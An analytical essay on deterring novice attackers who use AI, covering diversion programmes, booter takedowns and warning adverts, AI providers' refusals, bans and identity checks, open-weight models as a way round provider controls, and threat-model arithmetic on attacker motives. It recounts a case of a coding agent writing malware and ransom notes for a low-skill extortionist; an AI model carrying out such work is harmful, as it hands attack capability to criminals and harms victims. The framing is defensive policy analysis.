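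In the entry model, a legal outlet raises the effort *E* because it gives the person something better to do with the time. With AI, the half-hearted teenager from the earlier example expects a benefit of 10 against drawbacks totalling 6. If a hacking competition is fun enough to add 5 to *E*, the drawbacks rise to 11 and the teenager stops. For somebody who finds such competitions boring, it adds nothing and the attack goes ahead. Teaching that person about the law and the victims could raise *P* and *M*, the expected punishment and the discomfort, by a combined 5, and it doesn't require any interest in computers.

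The parts of the programme that deal with law, harm and parents should therefore transfer better to AI-reliant attackers than coding clubs and career advice do. The Cambridge survey supports this a little, since the reasons people gave for stopping were mostly about harm, illegality and growing up. But some also mentioned their careers, and nearly all the respondents had technical skills.

AI might also make the technical offer attractive to more people. In the RAND trial described earlier, AI helped beginners most with the first steps of a hacking challenge. A teenager who would soon have given up on a legal challenge might now get far enough to enjoy it. Police could test this cheaply by letting some participants use an AI agent in the challenges and checking whether they return more often than the others.

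For others, the better alternative may have nothing to do with computers. If AI brings in more impulsive attackers, they may resemble the participants with records of assault and criminal damage, who had the worst results. The National Crime Agency thinks poor impulse control may explain those results, and suggests exploring cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to recognise and change the thoughts behind their actions. A teenager who attacked the school's website over a row with a teacher may mainly need help settling it.

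### A separate track for money

The agency's officers report that people who commit cybercrime for money need different help from what the programme offers. The agency's evaluation suggests a separate track for them, with clear messages about ethics and penalties, supervised ways to earn money legally, and closer supervision by the adults around them. People who hack out of curiosity would stay on the existing track.

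The statistical case for a diversion track for people who hack for money is thin. It rests on the 15 participants with an earlier offence of false representation for gain, six of whom offended again. One more or one fewer reoffender would change the 40% rate by almost seven percentage points, and a fraud conviction doesn't prove that someone hacks for money. In the Cambridge survey, only two of the 21 people who explained their motives mentioned financial gain, compared with 13 who did it for fun. Judging by those answers, such a track would have had few participants around 2020.

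The idea is still sensible, because a 17-year-old who sells stolen accounts for quick cash has little reason to wait several years for a salary in cybersecurity. A supervised part-time job would pay sooner, and it needn't involve computers. How many people will need such a track depends on whether AI makes hacking pay better for beginners. The police could find out early by recording what each newly referred person hoped to gain and whether they, a friend, a booter or an AI did the technical work.

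## What deters people who can attack without skill?

Diversion programmes such as Cyber Choices deal with people someone has already noticed. Deterrence has to work on everybody else, by making them expect that an attack would do them more harm than good. Deterrence matters more once AI has created far more people who are able to attack but unwilling to.

### Certainty, speed and severity

Deterrence theory holds that the more certain, quick and severe people expect a punishment to be, the more it discourages crime. The threat of arrest therefore won't deter a 15-year-old who believes that police never trace hackers, even if police trace most of them. Lee and Holt (2020) point out in *Assessing the Factors Associated With the Detection of Juvenile Hacking Behaviors* that the threat of punishment can also come from parents or friends.

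In the simplest form of Becker's model, the certainty and severity of punishment are interchangeable. A 1 in 1,000 chance of ten years in prison is as bad as a certain 3.65 days. Doubling either the sentence or the chance of conviction raises that to 7.3 days.

In practice, the certainty of getting caught probably matters more than the severity of the punishment. Much of what a teenager fears, such as their parents finding out or police taking their computer, follows from getting caught, whatever the sentence. Becker also showed that if offenders like taking risks, a higher chance of conviction deters them more than an equal percentage rise in the punishment. In his model, liking risk means each extra unit of punishment hurts less than the one before.

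Quick punishment deters more because people care less about distant events. Suppose a teenager gives a punishment half as much weight for every six months of delay. An arrest 18 months after the attack, roughly the wait for the second Kaikatsu suspect, would then count an eighth as much as an immediate one.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) cites a long history of research suggesting that harsh sentences do little to deter crime. The paper also tracks denial-of-service attacks around several well-publicised sentences and finds no consistent effect. For example, attacks did not fall significantly after Adam Mudd was sentenced to two years of detention. They did drop after some other sentences, but the effect varied a lot between countries, and the largest drop coincided with other disruption to the booter market.

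### Which young hackers get found out?

Lee and Holt used a 2005–2007 survey of school pupils in 30 countries. Of 51,059 pupils, 3,733 (7.3%) said they had hacked. About a quarter of those, 943, said somebody had found out the last time they did it. The survey had no question about who found out, but it was probably a parent or teacher in most cases, because police arrest so few hackers.

Pupils who hacked undetected were more likely than non-hackers to have their own computer and phone, and they spent more time on screens. Those who got caught didn't differ from non-hackers in these ways. Having a private bedroom made no clear difference to either group. Lee and Holt suggest that a shared computer gives hackers away because other people notice unfamiliar programs on it.

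The survey also measured, on a three-point scale, whether parents usually knew whom their child was with. Each step up the scale went with 25% lower odds of hacking undetected, but no change in the odds of hacking and getting caught. So among pupils who hacked, those whose parents kept track of them were more likely to be found out. Pupils in towns of under 100,000 people had nearly twice the odds of being detected hackers, but about the same odds of being undetected ones.

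These results are old, and they don't cover how skilled the pupils were or what they had done. Pupils also decided for themselves what counted as hacking. Still, the risk a young hacker runs at home may be far higher than the risk of arrest.

AI could raise or lower the risk of getting caught. Parents may not notice a child using a coding agent, but if the model runs on a company's servers, the company has a record of every request. That record deters only people who know about it and think somebody might read it.

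The chance of getting caught also rises with the number of attacks. If a pupil has a 25% chance of getting caught for each hack, independent of the others, a pupil who hacks four times has a 68% chance of getting caught at least once. Somebody who uses an agent for a single serious break-in runs the risk only once.

### Adverts for people searching for an attack

Warning people is the cheapest way to change what they expect. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency paid for Google adverts warning that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Google showed them to young people in the UK who searched for terms related to booters. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025).

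Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American internet addresses, scaling both to 100 in June 2016. In 2017 attacks grew in both countries, with a slope of 3.2 in the UK and 5.3 in the US. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British one fell to −0.1. Growth in the UK resumed in August 2018, a couple of months after the adverts stopped. Because British attacks stopped growing but didn't fall, the researchers think the adverts put off new customers rather than existing ones.

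That would be a large return on a few thousand pounds, but the campaign was not the only thing that could have deterred attacks. On 19 December 2017, just before it began, a British court sentenced a 19-year-old over the booter vDOS, and attacks on the UK were about 20% lower than expected for three weeks. Police were also visiting booter customers at home, and the visits that Bada and colleagues evaluated began in March 2018, in the middle of the campaign.

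Later campaigns didn't clearly repeat the British result. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022. It compared the change in attacks on each country with the change in similar countries without adverts. Attacks fell by 36% in Portugal and rose by 30% during one of the Dutch campaigns. The other five results were not statistically significant.

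This is a better design than a comparison of two countries, but it could easily have missed a useful effect. Even an estimated 27% fall in attacks on Denmark could not be distinguished from chance. The data also record the victim's location, not the attacker's. In leaked records from one booter, only 48% of attacks on the Netherlands came from the Netherlands, so Dutch adverts could not have reached the people behind the rest. Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the British effect may have needed the home visits as well as the adverts, or that the original finding may not have been robust.

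It is also unclear how the British adverts worked, if they did. Collier and colleagues doubt that the adverts made people more afraid of arrest. Many booter customers believed the services were harmless and more or less legal, and the adverts contradicted this. In the entry model, the adverts may have raised moral discomfort *M* more than expected punishment *P*.

### Warnings at the point of attack

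An advert may appear weeks before an attack, or to someone who was never going to launch one. Researchers have also put warnings on honeypots, which are decoy computers for intruders to break into. *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), an overview by the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, starts from 25 techniques for making crime harder or less tempting. Researchers had tested only one of them, warning banners, against cybercrime in sufficiently rigorous experiments.

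*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014) describes two of these experiments. The first recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second 3,768 on 502. Some of the computers displayed a warning once the intruder was inside. The warning shortened intrusions, but it didn't reduce their number or make intruders leave immediately. On repeat visits, it had less effect when the computer had a fast connection. A fast computer is probably worth more to an intruder, so this result fits the idea that a mild threat works best on people with little to gain.

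Critics of these experiments point out that many of the intruders may have been automated programs. AI makes that problem worse because an agent can read a warning banner on the victim's computer but may carry on without telling its user. Shorter intrusions are also less reassuring when an agent can copy a database in minutes. A warning in the user's conversation with the AI model is much more likely to reach them before any harm is done.

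The National Crime Agency tried something similar in schools. In a four-week trial, pupils who looked for booters on a school network saw a warning about cybercrime and a suggestion to visit the Cyber Choices website, instead of just a notice that access was blocked. ITPro's *NCA plots education drive to crack down on children exploring cyber crime* reports that the agency saw a "significant reduction" in searches for booters and planned to extend the scheme to more than 2,000 schools.

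The agency gave no figures, so the trial is weak evidence. The old page had also blocked the sites, so any improvement must have come from the message, not the block. But pupils who see a page about cybercrime also learn that the school can see their searches, and they may have switched to their phones.

Better measurements of deterrence come from a very different crime. Pornhub showed a warning to users who searched for terms related to child sexual abuse material, with a link to a support service and a chatbot that explained what help was available. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026) reports that 82% of those users didn't search for such terms again in the same session. Some would have stopped anyway, and others may have gone to another site, so the warning itself must have stopped fewer than 82%.

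The wording of a warning may also matter. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) cites a study in which people judged messages about the law most likely to deter, and messages about how easy it was to get help most likely to make someone seek it. An AI model's refusal could include one sentence of each kind. For a teenager who wants to hack, the help could be a link to a legal hacking challenge.

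### Closing the services

Police have also gone after the booters themselves. On 14 December 2022, American, British and Dutch police led a takedown of 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. Of these, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, and all returned, after a median of 42 hours.

Vu and colleagues found that sites that returned at new addresses received 80–90% less traffic than they had at their old ones. Attacks recovered much faster than traffic did. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% after the first takedown, but for at most about six weeks. The second takedown had no statistically significant effect.

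Even the six-week fall in attacks may overstate the effect of the police takedown, because attacks often dip around Christmas. Two of the four datasets show a significant fall at the same time in the previous year, when there was no takedown.

| Intervention | Compared with | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK search adverts, 2017–18 | Attacks on the US | Growth stopped until August 2018 | Collier and colleagues |
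| Seven European advert campaigns, 2021–22 | Similar countries without adverts | One fall, one rise, five unclear | Moneva and Leukfeldt |
| Warning pages in schools | Not stated | Fewer searches, but no figures | ITPro |
| Ban on booter adverts on HackForums, 2016 | Expected trend | 30% fewer attacks for 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Takedown, December 2018 | Expected trend | 32% fewer attacks for 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
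| Takedown, December 2022 | Expected trend | 20–40% fewer attacks for up to six weeks | Vu and colleagues |
| Takedown, May 2023 | Expected trend | No significant change | Vu and colleagues |

Enforcement can also provoke people. After Dutch police helped close the booter Webstresser in April 2018, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks while they fell in most other countries. Collier and colleagues presume that these were reprisals.

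The takedowns may have had a slower effect on people's expectations. The National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered, and forum members began telling each other to avoid booters altogether. Vu and colleagues found more talk of arrest than five years earlier, when members mostly mocked the police as incompetent, and much less belief that booters were legal. They warn that there were few relevant posts.

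### Do half-hearted attackers give up first?

In the entry model, a small obstacle stops a half-hearted teenager but not someone who was already willing to attack before AI. The booter market seems a good place to test this, because *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) describes such markets as a large, loosely attached crowd around a small committed core.

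Inconvenient payment seems to deter many people who can attack without skill. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, customers of vDOS could still pay in Bitcoin, which is a nuisance but takes no hacking skill. Only 11% of those who had used PayPal switched, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite in their 2019 study. Some of the others may have found another booter that still accepted PayPal, however, and vDOS probably remained profitable.

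The booter ban on HackForums, then the largest hacking forum, is similar. It removed no attack tools and only made booters harder to find and compare, yet attacks stayed down longer than after any of the takedowns. The arrest of vDOS's alleged operators a few weeks earlier may have helped.

Operators behaved roughly as the model predicts. Almost half of those hit by the first takedown never came back. One had written that the income was risky and unsustainable. Nine of the 11 booters in the second takedown had already returned once, so their operators were presumably among the most determined, and all of them returned again. But they were also more practiced, and the median time from registering a new web address to having a working site fell from eight hours to two.

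Attacks more likely recovered because many customers moved to new booters, which the visitor data didn't cover, than because a small core launched enough extra attacks to make up for casual customers who had left for good. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery to smaller booters setting up, which supports this explanation. The evidence suggests that small obstacles stop weakly motivated people, but mostly for as long as the obstacles last. Growth also resumed soon after the British adverts ended.

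Even a short delay can prevent an attack by somebody with a passing grievance, though probably not by somebody who wants money.

### Which results carry over to AI?

The findings on small obstacles should carry over best, because people who use an AI agent to avoid learning hacking have already shown that effort puts them off. A refusal, a request for identification or a suspended account could be enough to stop them. Forum members' complaints about refusals, and the refusals in the RAND trial, show that guardrails hinder some users.

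Messages about the law may work less well against AI-enabled attacks. They seem to have helped with booters because customers misunderstood the law, but fewer people can believe that breaking into a company and copying its customer records is legal. A warning should therefore be more likely to deter a pupil who thinks it is fine to test the school's network without permission than somebody planning extortion.

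Takedowns are poorly suited to the main AI companies. Police can't shut down a product like ChatGPT over some teenagers' misuse, because it is legal and hundreds of millions of people use it for other things.

A break-in also does more lasting harm than a typical booter attack. Someone who gives up after one successful break-in may already have published thousands of medical records. Deterrence that works only after a first attempt is therefore much less useful against AI-enabled attacks, and controls applied when someone asks an AI model for help are more valuable.

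### What AI providers can do

Anthropic now blocks some requests to its most capable models in real time, including those for ransomware development and mass data theft, according to Guru and colleagues. Defenders also make some of the riskier requests, so Anthropic handles those through a Cyber Verification Program that lets security professionals keep working. OpenAI similarly reserves a less restricted model for vetted professionals. When Anthropic's investigators find serious misuse, they ban the account.

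The measured effects are on requests, not attacks. OpenAI's tests found that its newer model refuses more disallowed requests than an older one, but they didn't measure how many people gave up after a refusal. Similarly, a count of banned accounts doesn't show whether their owners stopped, came back or went elsewhere. Providers could learn more by randomly assigning users different refusal wording and checking how often each group makes a similar request in the following month. They would still miss anyone who moved to another model, just as Pornhub missed users who moved to other sites.

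An AI company can ban an account sooner and with far more certainty than a court can convict someone, because the company needs no extradition or trial. Losing an account is a mild penalty that hardly matters to a committed criminal, but it may matter a great deal to a teenager who relies on it for homework. Bans can deter only users who know that they happen.

Identity checks have a similar appeal, because somebody who has shown a passport can no longer assume that nobody will trace them. But the company then holds a file linking real names to questions about hacking, which thieves and governments would value. The checks also favour people with jobs, since a security company can vouch for its staff, while a 16-year-old practising for a competition may have nobody to vouch for them. Success in competitions would be a poor substitute for an employer's word, as both teenagers arrested over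 the Kaikatsu attack had done well in one.

One compromise would let unverified users practise on recognised training sites, whose owners invite attacks, and require verification only for work on other systems. This would preserve the legal outlet that Cyber Choices depends on. The British government also encouraged such learning through its £20 million Cyber Discovery programme for teenagers, which ended in 2021. ITPro reports that about 10,000 people took part.

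Age limits are cruder. A minimum age of 18 would have covered most of the Japanese suspects, but providers could enforce it only by checking every user's age. The limit would also shut out many more young learners than attackers, and it would not stop older offenders. A gentler option is for providers to tell a parent when a child's account triggers a serious refusal. Lee and Holt's results on supervision offer some support for this, as does the link the nine-country survey found between hacking and parents' approval. Neither finding shows that such a message would prevent an attack, and some children would have good reason to fear a parent's reaction.

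Reporting users to the police would do the most to raise the certainty of punishment, but mistakes would also do the most harm. Suppose 100,000 young people ask an AI model about hacking, and 2,000 of them are planning an attack. A filter that flags 90% of the planners and only 5% of the learners would flag 1,800 planners and 4,900 learners, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged users would be innocent. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever learners greatly outnumber attackers.

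The response should therefore depend on how sure the provider is. Showing a warning to 4,900 learners does little damage, while giving their names to the police could put some of them off computing for life. Guru and colleagues describe sharing technical indicators and findings with partners in government and industry, which helps defenders without requiring a report on every teenager who seems suspicious. A sensible rule would be to report a user to the police only after a person has read the conversation and found an identifiable victim or a clear plan.

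### Can open-weight models defeat these controls?

The main objection is that people can download an open-weight model and run it where no provider can refuse a request, ban an account or show a warning. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated how long these models take to catch up. If the same gap applies to RAND's hacking challenges, which Claude Code had solved by April 2026, open-weight models could solve them by about November 2026. Sometime in mid-2027, they would match the models that broke into AISI's hardest network.

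Developers of open-weight models can still reduce a model's hacking skills before they release it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. But the previous model had scored only 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. This kind of control does stay with the model after people download it, unlike a ban or a warning.

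The objection is strongest for committed attackers, who will put up with some inconvenience to avoid a provider's controls, and weaker for less committed ones. If most vDOS customers wouldn't switch from PayPal to Bitcoin, many teenagers probably won't set up their own AI model after a refusal. Provider controls can therefore reduce the number of attackers even if they barely affect the most dangerous ones.

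That advantage could disappear if somebody turns an open-weight model into a simple paid website, as booter operators did with denial-of-service attacks. Customers would then need neither skill nor patience. But the website would need an address, a way to take payments and a way to attract customers. In the booter market, police seized the addresses, PayPal cut off payments, and HackForums banned the adverts. Police could also set up fake websites so that customers couldn't tell which ones were traps, although this raises the same worries about entrapment as the fake booters did. The booter takedowns suggest that police would have to keep closing sites, because closing one batch would help for only a few weeks.

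## How should threat models count attackers and their motives?

Refusals, takedowns and diversion programmes stop different people. Choosing between them requires some idea of how many people would attack, what they want and how much damage they would do. A threat model, which describes who might misuse a system, how, and with what result, should provide this. AI developers have published a lot about what their models can do, and some rank attackers by skill, but they have published almost nothing about how many people would want to attack.

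### Skill tiers in developers' safety frameworks

Most large AI developers have a safety framework, a public commitment to add safeguards once a model can help with certain kinds of serious harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model gives about as much help as public sources do, or some technical help with known methods. A Tier 2 model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can, among other things, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

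OpenAI lists lower barriers to entry as a cyber risk, but none of its cyber tiers covers a beginner who breaks into one company. It mentions novices only in its tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a model reaches Tier 2 if it gives meaningful help to "novice actors", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a single cyber level. A model reaches that level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google doesn't specify how skilled the attackers are, although its equivalent level for weapons refers to actors with low to medium resources.

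*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording other developers had in force in 2025, which may have changed since.

| Developer | Version | Attacker named in the cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2026 | Small organisations |
| Google | April 2026 | None |
| Anthropic | 2025 | None |
| Microsoft | 2025 | "High" risk: low- to medium-skilled; "Critical" risk: low-skilled, or a well-resourced expert |
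| Amazon | 2025 | Moderately skilled, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking |
| Magic | 2024 | An expert, or a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | 2025 | None; compares the cost of an attack with black-market prices |

Microsoft's tiers come closest to accounting for novices. Microsoft rates help with major vulnerabilities as more serious when it reaches people with little skill, presumably because there are so many of them. If so, it is using skill as a proxy for the number of attackers, which is unreliable because most unskilled people don't want to attack anyone. In the invented example at the start, AI left 784,000 people able but unwilling to attack, and only 16,000 able and willing.

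Meta's comparison with black-market prices is useful because criminals who already pay for attacks will buy more if AI lowers the price. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly warned that AI could lower attackers' costs. But a teenager who has never paid for an attack may care more about effort than price.

Capability thresholds are useful because a developer can test a model before release without guessing what its users will want. The missing novice tier may also make little difference to when safeguards begin, since a model that can automate a whole attack for a small organisation can probably do so for a 15-year-old. The number of people willing to attack matters more for deciding how strong the safeguards should be and whom they need to stop.

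Counting attackers also matters more as models reach the top of the capability scale. Once a model is in the highest tier, further improvement can't change its rating, but the number of people misusing it could still grow tenfold. By August 2026, OpenAI had determined that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, and it was rewriting its main security document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

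Thresholds for severe harm can also exclude small attacks that together cause large losses. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Fifty thousand break-ins costing $20,000 each would total $1 billion, but each would fall far below that threshold.

Developers consider how likely misuse is. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) commits the company to evaluating the likelihood of severe harm with threat models that take its safeguards into account. Google's assessors can consider whether past data suggests a high or low rate of attempted misuse, and accept weaker safeguards if the rate is low. But neither company's framework includes an estimate of how many people would want to attack. Past attempts are also a bad guide when a model reaches a new level of capability, because few people try something they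 expect to fail at.

The industry's guidance doesn't fill this gap. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that some frameworks separate deliberate misuse from unintentional harm. The Forum also advises companies to write scenarios that specify the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact. A company could do all of this for an attacker such as a bored teenager without estimating how many such attackers there are.

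### Why Anthropic adds its risk scores

Anthropic's risk score for banned accounts includes intent. Guru and colleagues give up to 35 points for threat, 35 for vulnerability and 30 for impact. Threat covers how clear the person's intent is, how technically sophisticated they are, their attempts to avoid detection and other intelligence about them. Vulnerability covers how much the model could help with the requested harm, and through which product. Impact covers actual or potential consequences.

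Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Their example is an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit that could spread from machine to machine. With invented scores of 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, multiplication gives 0 and addition gives 50, which is slightly above the average for the accounts Anthropic banned.

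Addition is compatible with the argument at the start that threat is a product, because the two calculations serve different purposes. An investigator deciding which accounts to look at first should still consider a dangerous exploit when its maker's intent is unclear, and addition keeps such cases visible. The maker could become tempted to use the exploit or pass it to a friend, as the first Kaikatsu suspect allegedly did with his program.

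Summing points doesn't work for estimating harm, though, because ten accounts with 10 points each are not equivalent to one account with 100. To estimate harm, an analyst should still multiply, but replace "no clear intent" with a probability. If there is a 5% chance that somebody will release the exploit and a release would cost £1 million, the expected loss is £50,000, not zero.

Adding up points would also give many harmless people high scores if Anthropic applied the method to ordinary users. A student practising on a training site with a powerful agent could get most of the vulnerability points without wanting to hurt anyone.

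### Multiplying people, attempts, success and loss

A simple model of expected harm starts by dividing attackers into groups by their main motive. The expected yearly loss from each group is

*N* × *A* × *S* × *L*

where *N* is the number of people who try to attack, *A* the average number of attempts each makes in a year, *S* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *L* the average loss from a success. Adding the groups together gives the total.

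*N* includes people who try and fail, whereas the entry model counted only people able to attack, so ability belongs in *S* here. An analyst who excludes people without the skill and then also lowers the chance of success of those who remain for lack of skill has counted the same obstacle twice. AI can still raise both numbers, because more people will try something that looks easy.

All the numbers in the following example are invented.

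| Group | People | Attempts each | Chance of success | Loss per success | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrill-seekers before AI | 2,000 | 2 | 2% | £20,000 | £1.6m |
| Thrill-seekers with AI | 10,000 | 2 | 20% | £20,000 | £80m |
| Profit-seekers before AI | 1,000 | 10 | 20% | £50,000 | £100m |
| Profit-seekers with AI | 1,000 | 10 | 30% | £50,000 | £150m |

Total losses rise from £101.6 million to £230 million. Profit-seekers still cause most of them, but thrill-seekers account for £78.4 million of the £128.4 million increase, or 61%. Before AI, thrill-seekers caused less than 2% of losses, so an analyst could have ignored them.

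Halving the number of thrill-seekers would save £40 million a year, and so would halving their chance of success. The choice between them depends on what each would cost and whether it is still feasible. If all thrill-seekers can get a capable open-weight model, AI providers can do little to lower their chance of success, but potential victims can still lower it by fixing their own systems. Doing both would save £60 million rather than £80 million, because the second measure would halve only the losses that remain after the first.

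Fixing systems also works against both groups. If better security halved everyone's chance of success, it would save £115 million. A diversion programme aimed at thrill-seekers would not reduce the £150 million in losses from profit-seekers.

In the example, a thrill-seeker costs £800 a year before AI and £8,000 with it, so persuading one to stop is worth ten times as much as before. But a profit-seeker costs £150,000, nearly nineteen times as much as a thrill-seeker. Police with time for only one more investigation should normally choose the profit-seeker.

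The main difficulty is reaching enough thrill-seekers. Cyber Choices receives about 145 referrals a year. Even if all of them were thrill-seekers who then stopped, the programme would save £1.16 million a year, far short of £40 million. Only something that reaches thousands of people, such as a warning during a conversation with the model, could plausibly halve the group. School lessons could also reach thousands, but most of those pupils would never attack. If one pupil in fifty were a thrill-seeker and a lesson persuaded a tenth of those to stop, the lesson would save £16 per pupil.

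Group averages understate losses when the people who make the most attempts are also the most likely to succeed, so analysts should split such groups. Suppose half of the 10,000 thrill-seekers make one attempt each with a 10% chance of success, and the other half make three attempts each with a 30% chance per attempt. The averages are still two attempts and 20%, but there are now 5,000 successes instead of 4,000, and the loss is £100 million instead of £80 million.

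Rare disasters matter even more. If one of those 4,000 successful attacks shut down a hospital at a cost of £50 million, the thrill-seekers' total would rise from £80 million to £130 million. An agent makes such accidents more likely, since a user who doesn't understand a system can't judge what the agent's changes will do.

### What published models leave out

The closest published model uses the same four factors. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine scenarios, from an amateur altering invoices to a leading state stealing weapons designs. For each, they estimated the yearly loss without AI, then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. They combined the answers in a computer simulation that accounted for the experts' uncertainty.

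With the best AI of autumn 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. In some, AI mainly raised the number of attackers, and in others it mainly raised the chance of success or the damage from each attack. This variation is a reason not to rely on capability tests alone. Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact numbers for decisions, and agents have improved enormously since autumn 2025.

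Murray and colleagues infer motive from the type of attacker and the method of attack, rather than treating it as a separate dimension. Of their nine scenarios, five are about making money, one is about disruption with an optional ransom, two are about sabotaging electricity supplies and one is about espionage. None is about thrills or status. Even their amateur, who has several days and up to $1,000 to spend, wants to redirect a company's payments. The Bandai attack would not fit any of the nine scenarios.

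This omission was reasonable for their purpose. They preferred attacks that had been common and measured harm in dollars, and thrill-seekers may well have caused little financial loss before AI. In the invented example, the same approach would have left out the thrill-seekers and, with them, 61% of the later increase.

Murray and colleagues identify a related problem with attacks that hardly anybody has tried. They imagine "script kiddies", unskilled users of other people's tools, attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If the baseline has no attackers and no attempts, multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero, so the analyst has to estimate the new number directly.

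Threat models can start with easier crimes that have the same motive. More than 112,000 people registered with Adam Mudd's booter, which gives some idea of how many will launch an attack once it takes neither skill nor much money. Most of them would probably balk at breaking into a company, so the figure is better used as a rough ceiling for that market than as a forecast, though it is still more informative than an estimate of zero.

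Their method for dividing up the increase, which is also useful, credits each factor in proportion to the logarithm of its growth. In the invented example, the number of thrill-seekers grew fivefold and their success grew tenfold, so losses rose fiftyfold. Since log 5 ÷ log 50 is 0.41, the growth in people gets 41% of the credit and the growth in success gets 59%. A test of the model's hacking ability would help to predict the growth in success but would be little help in predicting the growth in people.

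*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse (2025)* models the risk that someone will synthesize a pathogen. Its model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, then estimates how long people spend on each one and how likely they are to succeed. A fixed number may be tolerable for pathogens, which still require a laboratory and a very unusual motive, but it would be a bad assumption for hacking, where the worry is that more people will try.

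A good way to include motive in a threat model is to estimate how long each attacker would keep trying. Somebody who gives up after ten minutes wants the attack less than somebody who keeps trying for a month. If a refusal adds two hours of work, it stops everyone who would have given up sooner. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI, and suggest that future work multiply their estimates by the chance of getting past the guardrails. That chance should be higher for profit-seekers than for half-hearted teenagers.

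Jackson and colleagues propose setting risk thresholds with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives. Their worked example is phishing, but the method could also handle motive. An analyst unsure whether an attacker wants money or attention could give each a probability, then revise both if a ransom note arrives.

The number of profit-seekers may not stay at 1,000 either. Hughes and colleagues describe criminal businesses that stop growing when too many of them compete for the same resources. If AI brings in more extortionists, they may have to share much the same pool of victims willing to pay. Thrill-seekers have no such limit, except that breaking into a company may stop impressing people once many teenagers have done it.

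### What changes for defenders

An organisation with nothing worth stealing has been able to assume that serious attackers would go elsewhere. That assumption becomes less safe as more attackers act for reasons other than profit. They may choose a target because it is famous, because they go to school there or because an AI agent found it easy to enter. A small charity should therefore judge its risk by both how exposed its systems are and how much its data would sell for.

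Incident response plans also tend to assume that the attacker wants something from the victim. An extortionist has a reason to return files after payment, because future victims won't pay otherwise. A thrill-seeker may delete the files for fun or publish them within minutes, and there may be nobody to negotiate with. Backups and limits on what each account can access help in both cases.

More attackers will be first-time offenders. Police won't have a record of them, and security companies won't recognise their methods from earlier campaigns. Arresting each one will also prevent fewer attempts. If a profit-seeker would make ten attempts and a thrill-seeker two, arresting each after the first would prevent nine attempts by the profit-seeker but only one by the thrill-seeker.

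Investigators will find it harder to tell who is behind an attack from how sophisticated it looks. Jackson and colleagues describe how, in early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used a coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. The agent wrote the malware, stole the data and drafted a separate ransom note for each victim. Anyone looking only at the results might have suspected an experienced gang.

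Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled people the company banned used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Because this gap is so small, the number of techniques a person uses is a very weak clue to their skill and an even weaker clue to their motive.

The old rule of thumb that attackers want money could become unreliable. In the invented example, profit-seekers carry out 2,000 of the 2,080 successful attacks before AI, so an investigator who always applies the rule is right 96% of the time. With AI, profit-seekers carry out 3,000 of 7,000, and the investigator is right only 43% of the time. Investigators would do better to look at what the attacker did with the access, such as demanding money, boasting or destroying files. Mistakes in hiding are another clue, although an expert can fake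 them.

A government that treats every sophisticated attack as the work of a hostile state may threaten another country over something a teenager did. It could also mistake a state's attack for an amateur's, because spies can use the same public AI agents as everyone else.

### Can anyone measure motives well enough?

One reasonable objection is that nobody knows how many thrill-seekers there are, so adding them to a threat model only makes a guess look scientific. Murray and colleagues' results support this concern. Their nine human experts, assessing one ransomware scenario, disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about the chance of success. One expert's figure with AI was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

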